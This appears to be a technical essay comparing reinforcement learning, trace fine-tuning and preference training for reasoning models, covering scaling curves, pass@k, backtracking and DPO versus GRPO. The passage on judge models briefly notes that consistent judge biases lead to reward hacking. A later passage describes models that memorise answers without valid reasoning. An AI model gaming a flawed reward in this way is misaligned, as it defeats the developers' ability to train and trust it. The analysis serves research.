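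They first varied one design choice at a time in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Then they combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and repeated its training with one choice at a time reversed, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. The largest run took 100,000. To each stable run they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate and *R*<sub>C</sub> is the pass rate after compute *C*. *A* is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness of the curve. For the standard ScaleRL run, *A* was 61%, *C*<sub>mid</sub> was 2,542 GPU-hours and *B* was 1.92. On this curve, 2,542 GPU-hours produce half of the possible gain, four times as many produce 93% of it, and ten times as many produce 99%.

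A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the next 50,000. The power law that researchers normally use for pretraining did much worse. It predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but the real rate was levelling off near 65%. The test was easier than its size suggests, because by the fitted curve the model had already made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The prediction therefore covered only about 5% of the possible gain. Khatri and colleagues also predicted 16,000-hour runs from their first 8,000 hours, and those runs were about as close to their ceilings.

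The table gives the fitted values for several versions of the recipe. Llama 4 Scout is a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters per token.

| Version | Ceiling (%) | GPU-hours to half the gain | Steepness *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8B model | 61.0 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 2,048 rollouts per batch instead of 768 | 64.5 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
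| 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16 | 59.5 | 2,936 | 2.07 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Repeated runs suggest that the ceiling has a margin of error of about 2 points. Longer rollouts and larger batches raised the ceiling by more than that, but made early progress more than four times slower. A developer who compared versions only in short runs would have picked the wrong ones. The larger model gave the biggest improvement, and it overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

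Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of their early recipe from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Changing the loss function also raised it substantially. How they normalised the advantages made little difference, and the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered when the batch size stayed the same. A length penalty worked no better than cutting off long traces.

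The paper is inconsistent about a system that sends new weights to GPUs while they are still generating text. According to the main text, the system speeds up learning and reaches a similar ceiling, but according to an appendix it also raises the ceiling. Most choices also mattered less in combination. When the team removed any one of them from the finished recipe, the ceiling stayed within the margin of error and mainly the efficiency changed.

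Some recipes became unstable before they reached a ceiling. The team's first baseline did so after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and its version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe after about 6,000. The instability usually began when 10% to 15% of rollouts were hitting the length limit.

Other researchers have found the ceiling hard to identify in shorter runs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted the first 200 steps of training with both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both curves were less reliable on coding and planning tests than on maths.

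How quickly a model improves during reinforcement learning also depends on the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. As total training compute for their 20-million-parameter chess model grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. These models are tiny, but the results suggest that developers may have to scale pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

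### When every rollout fails

Average scores can improve smoothly even when the model learns nothing from some problems. GRPO needs at least one success in a group of rollouts to learn from a problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, all 16 rollouts in a group fail 98.4% of the time, and the compute for those groups is wasted. Sampling until a success appears takes an average of 1,000 rollouts, or 10 million tokens if each rollout has 10,000.

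Mixing in easier problems may not help. *POPE* (2026) reports that a model can become less able to solve hard problems as it learns to solve easy ones. It proposes starting some attempts at a hard problem with a short piece of a known solution, while the model also practises the same problem without help.

Many recent methods give similar hints, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) works out when they are worth the compute. Let *p* be the chance that an ordinary rollout succeeds and *s* the chance that a guided one does. With *K* ordinary rollouts and *K*<sub>g</sub> guided ones, the chance of at least one success is

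$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{K}(1-s)^{K_g}$$

This chance is higher than with the same number of ordinary rollouts exactly when *s* is greater than *p*. With eight rollouts of each kind, *p* at 0.1% and *s* at 20%, the chance is 83%, compared with 1.6% for sixteen ordinary rollouts. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a full solution prefix raised the average reward on hard problems from 0.09 to 0.79. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) uses expert data to build verified successes and adds them only to groups that have none. *CoScale-RL* (2026) collects more written solutions for an unsolved problem, then switches to more rollouts once the model can solve it.

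*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, SRL, that rewards the model for producing the same steps as an expert, even if the model never reaches a correct answer.

1. A program splits an expert solution into its numbered steps. Each training prompt contains the problem and the steps up to some point.
2. The model writes its own reasoning, then the next step.
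3. The program compares that step with the expert's. The reward is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the amount of matching text and *T* is the combined length of the two steps. It ranges from 0 for no match to 1 for an identical step. A response in the wrong format gets −1.
4. GRPO updates the model as usual. The reward ignores the model's reasoning before the step, so the model can develop its own style there.

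Rollouts that would all have failed now get different rewards, so the model can learn from them. But similar text can have a very different meaning. If the expert's step is "14:50 to 17:20 is 2 hours 30 minutes" and the model writes "3 hours" instead of "2 hours", a character-by-character comparison still gives it 0.97. The correct version scores only slightly higher, and SRL discards groups whose rewards are nearly equal.

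Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1.1, a set of 1,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average of seven scores on four maths tests. R³ is an earlier method that starts the model near the end of an expert solution, gradually moves the starting point back, and rewards only the final answer.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's full traces | 16.6 |
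| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 24.5 |
| R³ | 26.6 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| SRL, then reinforcement learning with a verifier | 28.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help here, and SRL helped modestly. The seven scores listed for SRL average 26.9 rather than the reported 27.6, which would put SRL almost level with R³. SRL combined with a verifier still scores highest, 1.4 points above the recalculated SRL average.

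SRL did relatively better at fixing software. Deng and colleagues split 5,000 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 steps and trained a 7B coding model on them. When the model had to find the faulty files itself, it fixed 8.6% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, up from 3.2% before training. An existing model fine-tuned from the same starting point fixed 4.2%, but it was trained on different data, so the gap isn't due to the method alone.

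All these methods use written solutions where rewards are missing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that SRL needs good expert solutions that divide neatly into steps, and a student model that can already produce a sensible next step.

### Running out of good traces

More traces usually help, but each one adds less than the last. In its estimate for further fine-tuning, Thinking Machines Lab assumed that scores rise with the logarithm of the number of examples. If that holds, the score after *n* traces is *a* + *b* log *n*, and one more trace adds about *b*/*n*. The millionth trace then adds about 1/1000 as much as the thousandth. Gains from reinforcement learning flatten in the same way as compute increases.

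Difficult traces can even do harm if the student model is too weak. The s1 problems greatly improved a 32B model, but when Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on later traces for the same problems, its scores fell by 8 points on average. They attribute the drop to the model imitating a small set of long, complex examples too rigidly. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't repair the damage. A model they had fine-tuned on R1's final solutions without the reasoning reached only 17.4% after reinforcement learning.

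More data of the same kind may also fail to prepare a model for harder problems. Samiei and colleagues point out that for any set of examples a developer collects, someone can pose a problem that takes more steps to solve than any of them. Memorised short solutions will fail on such a problem, so the model needs to have learned a general procedure. They conclude that data alone isn't enough and that the model and its training must be designed to favour such procedures. Their argument is about what data can guarantee, so it doesn't show how far current models get in practice.

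Expert time is the tightest limit on human-written traces. If each problem took a specialist a working week, a thousand traces would take about 20 years of work, not counting the time to check them. As models improve, fewer people can write a solution that a model can learn from. Ord expects models that learn from human text to improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where they run out of better techniques to copy.

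Most developers avoid this limit by using a stronger model as the teacher, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that a student model can't become more capable than its teacher. Epoch AI likewise describes distillation as a way to make cheaper models once a frontier model can produce good traces.

A developer can raise this ceiling somewhat by sampling a teacher many times and keeping only its best attempts. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to solve visual problems with tools, does this with hints from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It keeps only hints that come from correct solutions, since Gemini may also fail the problem. On the hardest problems, no attempt is correct, so there is nothing to keep. A developer who uses a model as its own teacher then has the same difficulty as in reinforcement learning, because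 the model has no successes to learn from.

### Behaviours without a verifier

Khatri and colleagues' curves come from maths and coding problems, where a program can check answers at almost no cost. Developers also want models to give sound medical advice and to identify weak arguments and user questions that need clarifying. No program can reliably check responses on these tasks, so someone has to judge them.

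Human judges can't keep up with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's training used more than five million rollouts. Judging them at two minutes each would take one person over 80 years of full-time work, and the model would have changed since it produced the rollouts being judged.

A judge model is faster but uses a lot of compute. In the earlier worked example, generating and training on 16 rollouts for each of 10,000 prompts took about 102 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs. A 32-billion-parameter judge that only reads each rollout would use another 102 × 10<sup>18</sup>, doubling the total. A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring would use more.

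Judges also make mistakes, which reduce the little information in a reward. If half of the rollouts are good and about 20% of the judge's verdicts are wrong at random, each verdict carries at most 0.28 bits instead of 1. Averaging over many rollouts cancels out random mistakes but takes more compute. It doesn't correct consistent mistakes, such as a preference for confident answers, which lead to reward hacking.

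Fine-tuning needs far fewer judgements. If an expert takes half an hour to review a long trace, a thousand traces take 500 hours, and the developer can reuse the reviewed traces. But the reviewer has to decide whether every part of a trace is worth copying, because fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of it.

For some behaviours, the right trace also depends on the student. A trace that answers "I don't know" is a good example only for a student that hasn't learned the answer. If the student has learned it, the trace teaches the student to withhold it. A trace that confidently states a fact the student hasn't learned teaches the student to guess. The developer would have to test each student's knowledge before choosing its traces, and test again whenever further training changes that knowledge.

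## What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Reinforcement learning can cost dozens of times as much per token as fine-tuning on reasoning traces. That may still be worthwhile if the model learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It is less worthwhile if the model only learns to choose more reliably among solutions it could already write, because there may be cheaper ways to improve that choice. A test with one attempt per problem can't distinguish these two outcomes.

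### New ability or better selection

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. With a 1% chance per attempt, the model has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rose from 5% to 60%, but its pass@128 fell from 99.9% to 60%.

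In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in maths, coding and problems that include images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

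With so many attempts, a model can reach the correct number by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The result was the same in coding, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues also report that the base model already gave high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems.

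By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored well above its base model at every value of *k*, so imitating the teacher's traces had given it solutions that it didn't otherwise find. Similarly, in Qwen's comparison of training methods, only on-policy distillation raised the share of AIME problems solved within 64 attempts.

According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short reinforcement learning runs mostly teach a model to put its answer in the expected format, so much of the gain may not come from better reasoning. The paper also examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, all of which the base model solved within 64 attempts. Longer training did add something besides format, since another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking.

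### Replies from longer and harder training

Defenders of reinforcement learning answer that these runs were too short or used the wrong problems. The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for much longer and reported that it could then solve a wider range of problems. But ProRL started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's traces, so it can't show what reinforcement learning does without imitation.

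Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 can fall even as a model gains new abilities. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't raise the figure, but it makes the model's responses more alike, and the model can lose rare solutions to other problems as a result.

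In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with reinforcement learning for 20 passes over a set of maths problems. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, its average pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

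In their other experiment, which is harder to explain away, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, but they gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so training could still make those answers less likely.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided the uncertainty about what a base model already knows by training their own from scratch. Their models had only 100 million parameters and saw nothing but artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. The effect of reinforcement learning then depended on the difficulty of the problems:

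- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, it raised pass@1 but never pass@128.
- Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones of 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42 points.
- The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the base model's range.

The models also needed some exposure to a setting during pretraining. Reinforcement learning could extend their skills to a second setting, such as school problems instead of zoo problems, if 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not if only 0.1% did.

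This accounts for most of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues' maths models were trained largely on school and competition problems of a kind that Qwen's base models already handled well, so reinforcement learning had little to add. It is less certain whether large models gain new abilities in the same way as Zhang and colleagues' tiny ones.

A small amount of imitation can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the limit of its ability. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's traces for 20 problems near that limit, then ran GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The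 teacher may have supplied the new solutions, and reinforcement learning may have taught the models to produce them reliably.

### Fewer paths and more paths

Pass@k doesn't measure how many different ways a model can solve a problem. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) compared base models at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) with versions trained by reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning on R1's traces, and by both. Every model wrote 256 responses to each problem. A program grouped responses that shared many short character sequences, then counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect responses.

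The table gives the average number of groups per problem, with correct ones before the slash and incorrect ones after it. AMC is a maths competition that precedes AIME, and HumanEval is a coding test.

| Training | AIME 2024, 1.5B | AIME 2025, 1.5B | AMC 2023, 1.5B | HumanEval, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 | 23.6 / 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 | 5.8 / 4.6 |
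| Trace fine-tuning | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 | 48.9 / 8.4 |
| Both | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 | 26.6 / 3.5 |

Reinforcement learning removed many wrong paths and usually some correct ones, which is consistent with the fall in pass@k at large *k*. Fine-tuning added correct paths. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the wrong paths in place and that developers therefore need reinforcement learning afterwards to remove them. This fits the AIME 2024 results well, but on HumanEval fine-tuning alone cut the wrong paths from 54.4 to 8.4.

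The counts of correct paths also depend on accuracy, because a model with more correct responses has more chances to produce different ones. Some of the growth after fine-tuning may therefore just reflect higher accuracy. The loss of correct paths after reinforcement learning is more striking because it happened as the models became more accurate.

Matsutani and colleagues then split the responses into sentences and sorted them into 2,000 types of step. In every model, a few types appear very often, and frequency falls roughly exponentially with rank. Reinforcement learning made this fall about 2.5 times as steep, concentrating the reasoning in fewer types of step, while fine-tuning reduced it to about a third of its original steepness. Both methods also made the models return to earlier steps more often.

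### Learning to turn back

A model that has taken a wrong approach needs to backtrack, which means abandoning that approach and returning to an earlier point. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove that in a simplified setting, models learn to backtrack efficiently from outcome rewards but not from fine-tuning on the shortest correct paths.

They represent reasoning as a search through a network. *W* branches lead from a fork, and each passes through *K* pairs of points. *L* parallel links join the two points in each pair, and a single link leads to the next pair. Each branch ends at a leaf, and one leaf is the target. The model starts by choosing at random among the links at each point.

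Fine-tuning on shortest paths teaches the model to keep going forward when it is already moving forward. The examples contain no backward moves, so its behaviour when facing backwards stays random. Suppose *L* is 5 and the model has reached the end of a wrong branch. At the first point of a pair that it meets on the way back, five of the six links lead back. At the other point only one of the six does. The chance of retreating across the pair is therefore

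$$\frac{5}{6} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{5}{36}$$

or about 14%. If the model turns round anywhere, its training carries it straight back to the end of the branch. With 15 pairs, the chance of getting out in one try is about 1 in 7 trillion.

Reinforcement learning rewards reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for each step. Moving back and forth in a wrong branch takes extra steps, so training teaches the model to keep going back once it has turned around. With 15 branches of 15 pairs, the model trained this way needs about 900 steps on average, and its search time generally grows in proportion to *W* × *K*. Wei and Kim give *W* × *L*<sup>*K*</sup> for the fine-tuned model, and the odds above imply slightly faster growth. In the 15-branch case, even the untrained model does better than the fine-tuned one, since a standard bound for random walks puts its average search below 52,000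 steps.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The model is a table that chooses each move based only on the previous one, not the target, so learning to go forwards doesn't help it go backwards. During reinforcement learning, each rollout continues until it finds the target, so the problem of groups in which all rollouts fail never arises. A simple program that stops the model from repeating a move also removes the exponential gap and leaves the fine-tuned model only about *L* times slower.

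The most important assumption in Wei and Kim's theorem is that the examples contain no mistakes. Polished textbook solutions fit that assumption, but traces from reasoning models are full of "wait" and second attempts. Wei and Kim also prove that fine-tuning on traces from their own trained model transfers efficient backtracking completely. Their theorem is therefore an argument against training only on mistake-free examples, and a developer who already has R1's traces could in principle get the same skill by imitation.

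Experiments suggest that real models learn to backtrack less completely than in the theorem, where the probability of backtracking approaches 100%. *BODHI* (2026) tested models in about 2,500 positions where the only way to the goal was to reverse the last move. A distilled version of Qwen3-8B gave that move an average probability of 0.7%, and a version trained by reinforcement learning gave it 15.4%. For SmolLM3-3B the figures were 6.5% and 16.9%. Reinforcement learning helped both models, but they still usually failed to turn back.

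In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a base model backtracked an average of 24.2 times per trace. Reinforcement learning barely changed the average, at 23.9, but more of the backtracking occurred in attempts that ended correctly. Fine-tuning on demonstrations reduced the average to 14.4, even though the traces became longer, because imitating the demonstrations replaced the model's own useful pattern of backtracking.

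Fine-tuning on explicit examples of recovery can help. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a method in which a model explores, a program identifies its failed branches, and fine-tuning teaches the model where it should have gone back to. On a search task in a hidden network, a model trained this way solved far more problems than one fine-tuned only on correct paths. On broader tasks, models learned how to write a valid backtracking instruction more easily than when to use one.

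### A few decisive tokens

If reinforcement learning mainly selects among existing solutions, it may need to change very little. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four trained models with their base models on MATH500. The base model wrote a response, and at each token they checked whether the trained model would have preferred a different one. It did so at only 1% to 4% of tokens. Its choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average about second. (The paper's text says that there were no exceptions, but its own table lists up to 0.12%.)

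These disagreements occurred where the base model was uncertain. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is high when several tokens have similar probabilities. It was roughly 8 to 13 times as high at the changed tokens as elsewhere.

Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write and replaced its token with the trained model's whenever the two differed. Accuracy matched the trained model exactly, but this was guaranteed because both models always chose their most likely token, so replacing every disagreement reproduces the trained model's response word for word. The match is therefore not proof, as they treat it, that the few changed tokens cause the whole improvement. A more informative test used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, without checking for disagreement. This matched the trained model for one pair, came close for another,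 and gave part of the gain for the other two.

The finding that reinforcement learning changes few tokens is compatible with real growth in what a model can solve, because a few changes can have a large combined effect. If a response of 500 tokens needs ten corrections and the base model gives each the right token with a probability of 30%, it makes all ten only about once in 170,000 attempts, too rarely to find the solution with any practical number of samples.

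The cheaper substitute, ReasonMaxxer, applies these findings in four steps.

1. The base model makes several attempts at each of a small set of maths problems, and a verifier checks them.
2. The developer keeps only problems with both correct and incorrect attempts.
3. A program marks the tokens where the base model's entropy was high.
4. Training makes the marked tokens more likely if they came from correct attempts and less likely if they came from incorrect ones. It holds the model's predictions for all other tokens close to the original.

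The model generates all its attempts before training starts, so training doesn't alternate between rollouts and updates. Akgül and colleagues report using tens of problems, a few hundred rollouts and minutes on one GPU. They say the method matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on six maths tests, across three model families, at about a thousandth of the training cost.

ReasonMaxxer was compared with public models from fairly small projects, such as SimpleRL-Zoo and DeepScaleR. A thousandth of DeepScaleR's 3,800 GPU-hours would be about four hours. Nobody has shown that it can replace a run like R1-Zero's, in which responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. It also can't learn from a problem that the base model never solves. It still uses a verifier and the model's own mistakes, so its results cast doubt only on the need for constant fresh rollouts.

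### Transfer and forgetting

Reinforcement learning may also change how well a model handles tasks outside its training data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the usual reference. According to Wei and Kim, it compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic reasoning task and found that fine-tuned models tended to memorise the kind of examples they had seen, while models trained by reinforcement learning did better on unfamiliar versions.

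*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) suggests why reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting. A model can learn a new task equally well through many different sets of changes. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence, because it only reinforces text that the current model writes. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the text the developer supplies, however different that is from what the model would write. If this explanation is right, training on the model's own (on-policy) text does more to prevent forgetting than the reward does. On-policy distillation, which uses no reward, also restored the chat skills that Thinking Machines Lab's model had lost by training on company documents.

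Good results on unrelated tests aren't always evidence of transferable reasoning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight puzzles about networks and grids, and its MATH500 score rose by 21.0 points. It can't have learned much mathematics from eight puzzles, so the training probably brought out ability that the base model already had. A Llama model that had been pretrained on less mathematics gained 9.1 points.

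*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how imitation can lead to memorisation. A trace combines basic operations with decisions about which earlier result to use next. If every trace about trains subtracts the departure time from the arrival time and then subtracts the length of the stop, the student may learn both steps as a single routine and fail when a question needs only one of them. In reinforcement learning, the student makes varied attempts, some of which use the steps separately, and is rewarded for the ones that work.

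They tested this with artificial text-editing tasks. Models did best on new combinations when the fine-tuning traces had covered every basic operation, always as part of a longer trace, and reinforcement learning then focused on combinations missing from those traces. Their proof requires that the model already makes the useful move in some rollouts. Otherwise there is nothing to reward, which is one reason to fine-tune first.

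### When to switch

*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what each stage contributes. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 2,157 maths problems. The figure for reinforcement learning alone is the ceiling of a curve fitted to the run, the same kind of curve Khatri and colleagues used for ScaleRL.

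| Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone, estimated ceiling | 74.3 |
| Mixing both in one stage, best estimated ceiling | 72.7 |
| Trace fine-tuning alone | 76.9 |
| Trace fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 78.1 |

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave the best result, but reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points to a model that had already learned all it could from the traces. R1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning before it generated those traces, so the fine-tuned model had already gained some of the benefit.

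The ranking changes with a small compute budget. After 25 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs, several methods that used reinforcement learning had reached about 71.5%, and fine-tuning 69.8%. Fine-tuning needed roughly 40 times as much compute to reach its peak, not counting what was used to write the traces.

To decide when to switch to reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues track the loss on traces held out of training. They recommend switching once this loss has stopped falling or has just begun to rise. Before that point the model can still learn more from the traces, but if the switch comes much later, the model has fitted them too closely and has less room to improve.

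They also found that more traces raise the highest score a model can reach after reinforcement learning, and that harder traces raise it further. A set of 1,000 traces can give good scores quickly but leaves less to gain from reinforcement learning, so the score before that stage can be misleading. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* also reports that higher accuracy before reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to higher accuracy after it. Ding and colleagues found that the lowest loss on the held-out traces predicts the final score better.

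Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning matters most when the reward is poor. Rahman and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with very few problems, with wrong reference answers, and with substitutes for a verifier, such as the model's own confidence. Qwen models often still improved on maths and science. Llama models quickly learned to get the training problems right but gained much less elsewhere. With eight maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct neared its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points.

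The Llama models' responses were at least as varied as Qwen's, so a lack of exploration wasn't the cause. Their traces often didn't support their answers, which suggests that the models had memorised the answers without learning how to reach them, a failure that an outcome reward can't detect.

Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Base before reinforcement learning, using either full reasoning traces or only final solutions to the same problems. The model improved under all three kinds of weak reward after fine-tuning on the traces, but not after fine-tuning on the solutions alone. Additional pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect but couldn't replace the traces.

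## Whether preference training matches the standard methods

DPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning, even when the developer has to sample the preference pairs. The lower compute use is helpful only if the trained model behaves as well as one trained with reinforcement learning, and few studies test this fairly.

A fair comparison starts both methods from the same model and trains them on the same prompts. It also tunes the settings of each method, because a badly chosen learning rate can make either one look hopeless. An equal sampling budget is easier to overlook. To teach correctness, DPO needs a right and a wrong response to the same prompt, and GRPO likewise needs both in its group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that *G* attempts include both kinds when each attempt succeeds with probability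 *p*:

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 8 attempts will include both a success and a failure 34% of the time, and 16 attempts will do so 56% of the time. Sampling 16 times per prompt therefore lets a model learn from many more hard problems than sampling 8 times, whichever loss is used. Ready-made preference pairs complicate the comparison further because someone else has already sampled the responses, often from a different model.

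Lanchantin and colleagues come closest to meeting all four conditions. They used the same starting model and set of prompts for their runs and tried several settings for each loss. However, they don't state in the main text how many responses they sampled per prompt for DPO.

### Fresh samples and the choice of loss

As noted earlier, they found that DPO improves a good deal when the pairs come from a recent version of the model. They also ran GRPO on the same prompts. The maths prompts came from about 260,000 NuminaMath problems with checkable answers, and the general requests were 1,000 messages people had sent to ChatGPT. Each run used 40 H200 GPUs, 32 for training and 8 for generating responses. The table adds GRPO and two further tests. AMC 2023 is a set of competition problems, and Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a judge model to compare open-ended answers. The judge was an older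 GPT-4 model for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, samples refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
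| Online DPO | 58.7 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples mattered more than the choice of loss. Going from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points on MATH500, while online DPO and GRPO differed by only 0.6 points, less than the standard error of either score. The standard errors on AMC, about 5 points, are too large to rank the online methods. On general requests, online DPO led by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval, and GRPO led by 3.9 on Arena-Hard.

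Some algebra suggests why. Suppose *c* of *N* responses to a question are correct. Let *g*<sub>+</sub> be the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make a correct response more likely, and *g*<sub>−</sub> the same for an incorrect one. Lanchantin and colleagues subtracted the group's average reward in GRPO but did not divide by the standard deviation, so with rewards of 1 and 0 their GRPO update is

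$$\frac{c\,(N-c)}{N}\,\big(g_+ - g_-\big)$$

If DPO averages its loss over every pair of a correct and an incorrect response, and the model hasn't yet moved away from its reference, the DPO update is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(g_+ - g_-\big)$$

The two updates point in the same direction but differ in size, since GRPO gives most weight to questions that the model gets right half the time. One randomly chosen pair gives the same direction on average, with more noise. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' findings that neither using every possible pair nor adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss made a substantial difference. The equivalence doesn't hold for offline DPO, because it trains on responses that the current model may no longer generate.

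The version of preference training that matches GRPO therefore also needs a steady supply of new responses. Online DPO saves compute in the training step, where it uses two responses instead of the whole group, but it saves nothing on generation, which often takes most of the time, so it probably reduces GPU-hours less than FLOPs. Lanchantin and colleagues argue that refreshing the samples less often also saves time, but their main text reports no run times. They kept GRPO strictly on-policy and left GRPO with older samples to future work. DeepSeek and Khatri and colleagues both trained with slightly outdated rollouts, so GRPO can also save some time this way.

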